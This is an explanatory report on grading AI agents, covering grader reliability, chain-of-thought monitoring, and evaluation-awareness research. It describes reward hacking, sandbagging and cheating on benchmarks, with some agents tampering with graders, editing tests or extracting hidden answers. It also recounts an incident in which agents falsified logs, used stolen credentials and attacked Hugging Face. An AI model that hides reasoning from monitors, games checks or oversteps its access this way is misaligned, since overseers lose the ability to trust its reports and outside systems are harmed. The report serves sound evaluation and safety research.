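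Training can make this evidence less informative. If a grader lowers the reward whenever it reads about a plan to cheat, the agent can avoid the penalty either by giving up the plan or by no longer mentioning it. The loan experiment shows that a model can pass on information in a form its monitor misses, but it doesn't show that the monitor's penalty caused this. In one run the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still hid the information in its tone. The team thinks the model was already inclined not to mention nationality.

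In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its initial guidelines for training its most capable models. The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, reports that the guidelines say automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to evade monitoring of it. Developers should also adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model. They allow a separate monitor to read the reasoning and raise an alarm, and the reasoning remains useful as evidence as long as the alarm doesn't affect the reward.

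While training some of its recent models, OpenAI accidentally gave graders access to the models' chain of thought (CoT), which is their written reasoning. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a reviewer at the safety research group Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and mostly agreed with the company's analysis. OpenAI has also released tests that other developers can use to track how informative their models' reasoning remains.

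Safety researchers say that GPT-6 Astra appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). If so, graders would have less reasoning to read and would have to rely more on the agent's tool calls and their results. The harness records these whether or not the agent explains them, but a grader has to know enough about the work to understand them.

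## How reliable are human experts and AI models as graders?

Experienced professionals often disagree about which of two pieces of work is better. When they do, it's hard to say whether an AI grader that sides with one of them is right. This disagreement limits how precisely anyone can measure an AI grader's reliability.

### How often experts agree

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured this disagreement on realistic work. The OpenAI team collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and published 220 of them. For each published task, experts in the same occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled results, which showed whether they preferred a model's work or a professional's. A first review took 109 minutes on average, while the task itself took 404. The graders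 could sometimes guess where a result came from, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally gave its own name.

A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if they prefer the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the absolute difference between them. Agreement between two experts who graded the same work averaged 70.8%, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

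A simple model shows what 70.8% might mean. Suppose one result in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability *q*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.708

and *q* is about 0.82. Even a perfect grader would then agree with any one expert only 82% of the time. The majority verdict of three experts would be right about 92% of the time, which is a good reason to compare AI graders with panels instead of individuals.

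Experts can also disagree because they have different priorities, but the model counts every disagreement as an error. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 on accuracy. An expert who cares about the look of a slide deck and one who checks the sums could prefer different results without either being wrong. Adding more graders won't resolve this kind of disagreement, though a rubric that sets a weight for each quality might.

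A preference also doesn't show whether the work is usable. OpenAI asked other experts to review GPT-5 results that had lost to a human's. They judged GPT-5's work better in about 23% of their ratings, bad or catastrophic in about 29%, and acceptable but weaker in most of the rest.

### The automated grader and its own relatives

The GDPval team also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. In the simple model above, this means it picked the better result about 74% of the time, compared with 82% for an expert, so the five-point gap in agreement corresponds to about eight points in accuracy. These figures exclude 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't assess them reliably, for instance because it had no internet access. The team still recommends using human experts.

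Experts agreed most with each other, and with the automated grader, on the work of weaker models. Poor work is easier to recognise, and graders also agree more often by chance when one side usually wins. GPT-4o's work beat the human's only 12.5% of the time. Two graders who each chose GPT-4o at random in one case out of eight would agree 78% of the time (0.875² + 0.125²) without looking at the work. High agreement on a weak model is therefore poor evidence that a grader can judge close cases, which become more common as models improve.

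The automated grader agreed with experts less on the work of capable OpenAI models than on that of other companies' models, where its agreement came closer to the level among experts. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output. Lower agreement fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because agreement would also fall if the grader underrated OpenAI's models. Self-preference is also hard to separate from quality. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may prefer its own text because the text is better. A fairer test would use pairs of outputs that experts have already ranked, and count how often the AI grader disagrees with the experts in favour of models from its own developer and how often it does so against them.

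### One rubric or an elaborate pipeline

Later tests of AI graders have had very different results. In LH-Bench, the study of web interfaces, AI judges and a human expert agreed barely better than chance on single runs. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, found fairly small errors on work that experts had already scored against fixed rubrics. The team, at the research organisation RAND, compared five ways to set up an AI grader:

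- giving it the whole rubric in one request;
- having a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first;
- grading each item on a list in a separate request and adding up the results;
- splitting the rubric into weighted sub-criteria;
- letting a program called DSPy rewrite the instructions to reduce errors on invented practice examples.

The table shows the average error of GPT-4.1, one of the five models tested, as a percentage of the scoring scale. "Split up" refers to sub-criteria in the first two rows and to separate list items in the other two.

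| Work graded | Whole rubric | Split up | Rewritten rubric | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 13.6% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| Responses to harmful requests | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.6% | 46.9% |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| Agents ordering DNA | 3.8% | 8.6% | 13.3% | 18.8% |

Grading with the whole rubric gave the lowest error or came very close to it. The report's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares this method with two weaker graders, an older model trained for grading and the small GPT-4.1 nano. On essays and biology, most differences between the methods are small.

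Some of the elaborate pipelines may have broken. On the DNA task, four of the five models had exactly the same error after DSPy rewrote their instructions, which suggests that all four gave identical grades, perhaps the same grade to every run. Dev and colleagues suspect that DSPy fitted the instructions too closely to its practice examples. Their results are a good reason to try the simple method first, but weaker evidence that extra structure harms grading in general. Structure helped some weaker models. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers fell from 26.3% to 15.5% when it graded them one item at a time.

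The team also recruited two groups of three non-experts. GPT-4.1 graded essays more accurately than administrative assistants and did about as well on biology as research assistants who had taken at most an introductory college course. It cost less than a thousandth as much. These results make a good case for replacing non-expert graders, but they don't show that GPT-4.1 could grade an agent more capable than itself, since the biology answers came from Mistral-7B, a much weaker model.

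An average error also doesn't show how often bad work passes. GPT-4.1's error on essays is about 0.7 points on a scale from 1 to 6. That may be accurate enough to compare two schools, but if the pass mark is 4 and most essays deserve a 3, a grader with this error could pass many that should fail.

### Judges that can open the files

A grader who reads only the trajectory may believe an agent's false report of what it did. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges do better when they can investigate. The benchmark has 516 recorded runs on 155 tasks, which involve web searches, files, databases and office documents. On search tasks, the judge could visit web pages before deciding whether the run had succeeded. On the other tasks, the team replayed the agent's actions to restore the environment's final state, so the judge could also check the files or query the database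 before deciding.

The team scored judges with F1, which combines the share of approved runs that succeeded with the share of successful runs the judge approved. Access to tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77. But using a stronger judge can help as much as adding tools, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 from the record alone.

F1 hides which kind of error the tools prevented. These are DeepSeek's error rates:

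| Type of work | Bad runs passed, record only | Bad runs passed, with tools | Good runs rejected, record only | Good runs rejected, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
| Databases | 70% | 57% | 11% | 6% |
| Multi-step web searches | 21% | 36% | 49% | 17% |
| Slides | 11% | 11% | 54% | 21% |
| Spreadsheets | 33% | 19% | 28% | 21% |

With tools, DeepSeek rejected fewer good runs in every category, but it still passed about half of the failed file tasks and became more lenient on web searches. The tools helped GPT-5 mini more against false passes, which fell from 37% to 9% on spreadsheets. It still passed 38% of failed file tasks. The office categories are small (38 spreadsheet runs, for example), so their percentages are rough. Both models are now old.

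Most of DeepSeek's remaining errors came from misreading tool output or reasoning badly about correct evidence. In one task, the agent had to move every file with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each behind. The judge found all the duplicates and worked out the strict reading of the instruction, but still approved the run because the agent's interpretation was "defensible and consistent". In another, the agent had to fix a bug in a machine-learning program but changed an unrelated line. The judge read the whole file but concentrated on the agent's edit and never checked the faulty line.

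### Correcting a pass rate

False passes distort a score most when good work is rare. Suppose 10% of an agent's work is good, and the grader passes 90% of good work and 20% of bad work. Out of 1,000 pieces, it passes 90 of the 100 good ones and 180 of the 900 bad ones. The pass rate is 27%, nearly three times the real share of good work, and two-thirds of what passed is bad.

Anyone who knows the grader's error rates can undo this distortion. If *p* is the real share of good work, then

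observed pass rate = p × true pass rate + (1 − p) × false pass rate

Solving for *p* gives

p = (observed pass rate − false pass rate) / (true pass rate − false pass rate)

In the example, this is (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 10%. The formula gives the overall share of good work but doesn't show which of the 270 approved pieces are good.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. Suppose an evaluator estimated the false pass rate by giving the grader 50 pieces of work known to be bad, and the grader passed 10. The estimate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. For an observed pass rate of 27%, a false pass rate of 11% gives a corrected share of good work of about 20%. A false pass rate of 33% gives a negative number, which means that false passes alone could account for all the work that passed. The true share of good work could therefore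 be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

The formula also magnifies errors in the observed pass rate, and it does so more when a grader is worse at telling good work from bad. On the file tasks, DeepSeek with tools passed 91% of good runs and 49% of bad runs, a difference of 42 points. The formula divides by this difference (0.42), so an error of one point in the observed rate becomes an error of about 2.4 points in the corrected rate.

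### When better agents produce more convincing failures

The formula assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for every agent. This assumption is likely to fail when agents get better at producing plausible work. A weak agent often fails in obvious ways, such as leaving out a file or handing in a program that won't run, while a stronger agent may hand in a complete, neatly formatted report that contains a wrong number.

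Suppose a new agent does no more good work than the old one, but its bad work is convincing enough to pass half the time:

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real share of good work | 10% | 10% |
| False pass rate | 20% | 50% |
| Observed pass rate | 27% | 54% |
| Share of good work after correcting with the old 20% rate | 10% | 49% |

The corrected figures show a nearly fivefold improvement, even though the new agent is no better than the old one. Using the new agent's real false pass rate in the correction would give the right answer, (0.54 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 10%, but the evaluator would have to know that this rate had risen to 50%.

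The evidence that this happens in practice is indirect. In GDPval, graders agreed less about more capable models, but the larger number of close cases could also explain that. AJ-Bench shows that error rates can vary a lot for other reasons. The same judge, when given tools, passed 11% of bad slide presentations and 57% of bad database runs, so an error rate measured on one type of work may be useless for another.

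The evaluator can measure the rates again by having experts check a sample of the new agent's work. But if the experts also find the bad work convincing, they will record false passes as correct ones, so the measured false pass rate will be too low and the corrected result will still overstate the agent's performance. The evaluator can avoid relying on experts' verdicts by planting errors, as Scale AI's team did when it altered one number in each document. But planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the agent's own.

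### Reading 1,300 trajectories with AI

Some records are too large for people to check. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The three investigators had about 1,300 trajectories and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Many trajectories were millions of tokens long. Even if each trajectory were only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all.

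The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. These agents often managed other agents, and together they wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. That is roughly $300 per trajectory, although the $400,000 also covers the analysis of the messages.

To check parts of this work, METR read excerpts by hand and compared reconstructed times for the agents' actions with 20 exact times supplied by OpenAI. It also picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had sent each one. Based on the results, it estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. It merged two categories of cheating that an AI classifier was especially bad at telling apart.

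Comparing times and tracing messages tested whether the data were accurate and complete. The AI readers' interpretations were harder to check, because a short excerpt often made little sense without the events around it. The investigators still found several errors. One AI reader left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of trajectories.

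The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent-looking description. The AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested the first reader might have been too harsh, since other agents had approved the change.

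GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and it made up about 5% of the agents. METR didn't catch its AI readers lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed if they had. The trajectories weren't fully reliable either, because in about 7% of them agents had falsified the record of some of their own tool calls, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment.

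METR believes that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors. It doesn't give an error rate, which would have required trajectories with known answers. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured AI auditors' accuracy on shorter tests whose logs METR's reviewers had labelled by hand. When set to wrongly flag 5% of the runs without misbehaviour, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Most of the sandbagging came from models told to underperform, so spontaneous cases might be harder to spot. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to do the labelling.

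A false alarm rate of 5% can make most alarms false when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 runs involve sandbagging. The auditor flags 800 of those 1,000 runs and 4,950 of the other 99,000, so 86% of its alarms are false. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors aren't yet suitable where someone has to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. In this example, the auditor flags 5.75% of all runs, and the correction formula, (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), gives the right answer of 1%. But if the auditor's false alarm rate on a new agent is 6%, a calculation that still assumes 5% gives 2.3%, so sandbagging appears to have more than doubled even if the new agent sandbags no more often than the old one.

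## How do agents get a score without doing the task?

Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the task's author did not intend, without doing the work. The agent in the RepoMod trial that wrapped the original programs instead of translating them was reward hacking, and so is a coding agent that deletes a failing test. Evaluators often call this cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses the word without implying intent to deceive, since an agent may have misunderstood the rules.

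### What cheating looks like

Some agents tamper with the grader. Hall and Thompson describe a METR test in which o3 had to build a system for solving a programming-contest problem. The model found that it shared a code library with the grader and changed the scoring function so that every submission would pass.

Other agents look up the answer. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old test records at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They found agents looking up walkthroughs of cybersecurity challenges and newer versions of the programs they had to repair.

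An agent can also satisfy the literal conditions of a check without doing the intended task. One of CAISI's benchmarks requires agents to exploit a particular weakness in a server. Some agents crashed the server in other ways and still passed.

Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its builders implemented it. Crashing the server therefore counts as cheating even if no rule forbade it. But users often want an agent to find a shortcut, and OpenAI says this makes the boundary between a useful shortcut and cheating difficult to draw in training.

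Agents sometimes reach the right answer by a forbidden method. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, tested 16 agent systems on 750 real patient cases. Up to one in five correct verdicts rested on an investigation that the case writers had explicitly prohibited.

### Why long tasks leave more room for it

Changing a scoring function takes about the same effort whether the task would take a person ten minutes or two weeks. Doing the task honestly gets harder as tasks get longer, so cheating accounts for a larger share of passes on long tasks. Suppose an agent honestly completes 80% of short tasks and 10% of long ones, and passes another 5% of runs at each length by cheating. Cheating then accounts for about 6% of its passes on short tasks and a third of its passes on long ones.

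Long runs also give an agent more time to explore and more failures to respond to. OpenAI found that the longer its agents could work on a difficult cybersecurity test, the more likely they were to probe the software meant to contain them. Some pursued riskier strategies as they reasoned more.

Training can reinforce this behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs, but it found a flaw in that interface, gained access to the library and copied it. The copy earned a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. In another task, the agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, although the site had no function for this. It gave itself administrator rights and used them to change the time, and training rewarded this too. OpenAI tries to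 fix broken training tasks, but says it can't ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way.

A stronger agent can carry out cheats that a weaker one can't. Measurements conflict on whether stronger agents are also more inclined to cheat.

### Measuring how often agents cheat

It is usually hard to know whether an agent passed a test honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making honest success impossible. It takes coding tasks from existing benchmarks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written specification. In one task, a function that counts certain numbers should return 2, but the altered test expects 3. The agent has instructions to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if a test is wrong, so any pass violates those instructions.

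GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of a set of shorter, single-file problems with one wrong expected value. The agents had more tools on SWE-bench, so length alone may not explain the difference. Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions prohibited. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, or that returned different answers to the same input on successive calls.

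On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when Zhong and colleagues replaced a loose instruction with the strict one. On the SWE-bench version, the rate fell only from 66% to 54%. The loosest instruction told the agent both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so a high rate under that wording is partly a response to conflicting orders.

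AISI tested five newer models on cybersecurity tasks, nearly all of them solvable, and used an AI monitor to look for attempts to cheat. All five tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the rate was lowest for Claude Mythos Preview, at 7.8% of runs, and highest for GPT-5.4, at 14.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 12.6%.

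| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passes by GPT-5 on impossible SWE-bench tasks | 54% and 76% |
| AISI | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Hamin and Edelman | Runs that passed because of detected cheating | 0.1% to 4.8%, depending on the benchmark and type |

ImpossibleBench shows what agents do when they can't succeed honestly, so its rates don't apply to ordinary tasks. The other two sets of figures are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed some cases. Many attempts fail, which is one reason CAISI's rates are lower than AISI's.

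Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating. It attributes differences in cheating largely to how developers train their models, which would also explain the Claude results.

### One model with three time horizons

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with such runs:

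| How cheating runs count | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That is about 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

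Each rule assumes something different about what the agent would have done if it hadn't cheated. Suppose ten runs include three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheating runs. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a success rate of 30% and assumes that the agent would have failed all four. Counting them as successes gives 70% and assumes that it would have succeeded in all four. Leaving them out gives 50% and assumes that it would have succeeded as often as in the other six.

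The assumption behind the 270-hour estimate is the least plausible, because extracting an answer from a grader takes a different skill from the one the task measures. Agents probably cheat most when they are stuck, so discarding the runs where they cheated removes hard cases and makes the agent look better. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

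Counting cheating as failure is probably too harsh, since Sol may have cheated on tasks it could have done. But the resulting figure, 11.3 hours, is the easiest of the three to defend because it includes only passes that appear honest. It isn't a strict lower bound, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. METR considers none of the figures robust. It used the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Closing the loopholes and repeating the affected tasks would give better evidence than any of the three rules for scoring cheating.

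### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each task, the agent gets software with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

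Some of the tasks were impossible, because not every vulnerability in the benchmark allows an attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of the impossible tasks left a request for help in a store of software packages that all the agents could reach, and other agents replied. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the store as a message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

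Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the grader would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. They therefore looked for ways to fake a legitimate solution, including swapping the target software, altering their logs and interfering with the grading. Agents also warned newcomers not to look at a generated flag, because they expected the grader to disqualify any agent if a flag appeared too early in its record.

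METR concluded that the attack grew out of these projects, and that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked rather than steal answer keys. OpenAI's technical report emphasises the search for solutions online. That fits some of the earlier events, such as on 9 July, when an agent broke into an application on the cloud platform Modal to look for a solved task. METR's explanation fits the main attack better, since most of the agents already had their flags and another copy would not have helped them. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the grader never made the extra check.

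In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. This suggests that ordinary users face much less risk than the incident implies, though OpenAI reported the figure itself and measured it on the same benchmark.

Agents reached real systems in other tests and training runs in 2026. In May, agents in a separate OpenAI training workload used exposed credentials to set up an unauthorised relay on Hugging Face. During an AISI test, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI had misconfigured the task, so it too was impossible to complete.

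### When the score is too low

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes an agent look weaker than it is. To underperform only in tests, an agent needs some evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises when it is being tested.

There is good evidence that models think about tests. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as it trained them for capability, in capability tests and games as well as in tests of their values and conduct. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

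None of this shows that the models sandbag. The agents on ExploitGym thought constantly about their grader, but they were trying to get a higher score.

An evaluator can look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, but the model may act on a belief it never writes down. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use a more direct method for a related question. They give a model contrasting beliefs about what graders want and measure whether its behaviour changes. If it does, the belief affects the behaviour even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. An evaluator could similarly present the same work as a test and as an ordinary request, though the comparison would fail if the model recognised the ordinary request as a test.

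Sandbagging is harder to measure because nobody knows what the model could have scored. Researchers usually create examples by telling a model to fail and then deleting that instruction from the record.

An agent may be able to mislead an evaluator by failing only a few tasks. Suppose a decision depends on five difficult tasks in a test of 200 runs, with one run per task, and the agent deliberately fails only those five. An auditor as good as Hall and Thompson's best, which catches 80% of sandbagging and wrongly flags 5% of other runs, would flag about 14 runs, four of them sandbagging. It would flag about ten if the agent were honest, so the total is weak evidence of sandbagging. A person can read 14 trajectories, but may not be able to tell a deliberate mistake from an ordinary one in work they don't fully understand.

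An honest success shows that an agent can do a task, but an agent that fails may still be able to do it. Similarly, seeing no misbehaviour doesn't show that an agent is well behaved. METR took some comfort from how easy Sol's cheating was to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed far fewer problems, since that model might have learned to hide them.

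### Remedies and how agents get around them

Hiding the tests works well against agents that edit them or write code to fit them. In ImpossibleBench, it reduced successful cheating almost to zero. It also lowered honest scores, because the agents could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored the honest scores. Read-only access also stopped most cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, but not by models that cheated in other ways.

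Agents also must not be able to access hidden tests. GPT-5.6 Sol got information about METR's hidden tests through its intermediate submissions, and OpenAI's training agent reached the hidden library through the interface it had for comparing outputs. Running the grader on a separate machine after the agent has finished removes many of these ways to get access, but it gives the agent no feedback during the work and doesn't prevent it from using answers already on the internet. Hamin and Edelman recommend that each benchmark have standard rules for what agents may use, so that evaluators agree on what counts as research and what counts as cheating.

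Giving agents a way to stop can greatly reduce cheating. Zhong and colleagues let agents report a faulty task to a human and end the run. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Some agents may also use this option to avoid tasks that are merely hard.

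Evaluators review trajectories to find cheating they failed to prevent. Asking the agent is unreliable, since the models in AISI's study described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of a prohibited action in 40% of its cases.

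AI auditors were good at detecting reward hacking in Hall and Thompson's test, but the test didn't count a miss if the cheating had also fooled METR's human labellers. ImpossibleBench avoids this problem because every pass is a violation. AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on its short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. The monitors are older models, so current ones may do better, but the drop on more complex work suggests that monitors could miss even more cheating on tasks that take days.

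Deliberate opportunities to cheat, such as these impossible tests, are therefore useful for checking monitors as well as agents. But they cover only the kinds of cheating their designers thought of, and an agent that recognises the test may behave well there and cheat elsewhere.

Work graded against a rubric needs other remedies, because an agent can raise its score without tampering with the grader or looking up an answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on rubric scores and had three other AI judges assess the results. Scores rose partly because a weak grader gave credit that better graders would not. A stronger grader reduced this problem, but the rubric still left out important faults. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. After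 training, answers were more complete and contained more of the items listed in the rubric, but were less accurate, concise and relevant.

In September 2026, Scale Labs proposed rubric dropout, a one-line change to this kind of training. It is named after dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Rubric dropout presumably leaves out some of the rubric's criteria at random, so the model gains less by exploiting any one of them. Scale Labs reports that this mitigates reward hacking with virtually no extra overhead. But if the rubric has no criterion for factual accuracy, leaving out other criteria won't make the model's answers more accurate.

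## Does a high score predict useful work?

An agent can pass every check honestly and still produce work that nobody can use without revision. A program can check whether code returns the right output, but it can't easily check whether a colleague could maintain the code or whether an experiment was worth running.

### Code that passes but can't be merged

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared whether an AI agent's code passed the tests with whether it was fit to merge into a project. The 18 tasks came from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. They had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them in a basic harness, without seeing the tests that came with the maintainers' own solutions.

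One task was to write a function that extracts part of a text by counting visible characters, so that a family emoji counts as one character even though the computer stores it as several. The 26 tests run the function on emoji, Hindi, Chinese and awkward inputs. They can show that the function works, but not whether the agent also wrote adequate tests and documentation, which a project with hundreds of contributors needs.

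The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs. The researchers then read 15 submissions and found that none could be merged without substantial extra work.

| Problem found | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
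| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the problem in the first row, the problems were about as common in the submissions that passed as in those that failed. A pass was evidence that the code worked, but it was little evidence of anything else. However, the sample included only four passing submissions. Even if 60% of all passing submissions were fit to merge, a sample that small could contain none by chance.

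The rejected work still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the maintainers took to do a whole task. METR calls these estimates very rough, and the people who made them had not written the original solutions.

The 38% is also close to what METR's time horizon would predict, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time on benchmark tasks of about an hour. The benchmark therefore predicted test results on real projects fairly well, but not whether anyone could merge the code. METR thinks this may help explain why AI tools slowed down experienced developers in the earlier trial that the 18 tasks came from.

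Agents have become much better since then. The maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun would have accepted the changes behind about half or more of the gains by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and Sumner merged the Bun rewrite. Neither result is directly comparable with none out of 15, because the speedrun figures are shares of a speed gain, and Sumner supervised his agents. But they show that agents can now write code a maintainer will accept. The speedrun's maintainer would have rejected the changes behind a large part of the gains, though, even though those gains were real.

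### Why checkable skills may improve first

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a program can easily supply one for code and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. However, Epoch AI had too little early data to be confident that there was none.

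In a passage that Witkin quotes, Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scoring makes their tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. Their tasks also involve no other agents, and few require the agent to use a scarce resource efficiently. Lee adds that goals in a real workplace may change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. He expects the abilities that researchers can measure to diverge from the ones people care about.

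In METR's 2025 study, Claude's documentation and code quality fell short but were not hopeless, so they might be improving as fast as its ability to pass tests, from a lower starting point. In that case, a rising score would still predict more useful work, with a delay. Developers could also use AI judges to reward qualities that a program can't check, if the judges are good enough.

### Tasks that need judgement

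METR's update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tasks of this kind. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers rated the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The first result is zero, but what it shows depends on how strict the standard was and how many designs were judged. A score of zero is very poor if METR's staff would accept half of their colleagues' proposals, but much less informative if they would accept one in twenty. Zero out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%, and zero out of 50 with a rate of up to about 7%.

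The philosophy task tests a model's judgment rather than its ability to produce work. This matters for whether AI judges can replace programs as a source of rewards, because a model that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one can't be used to train another model to write strong ones. People disagree about philosophy, so the comparison depends on whose scores METR treated as correct. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised the models fell short.

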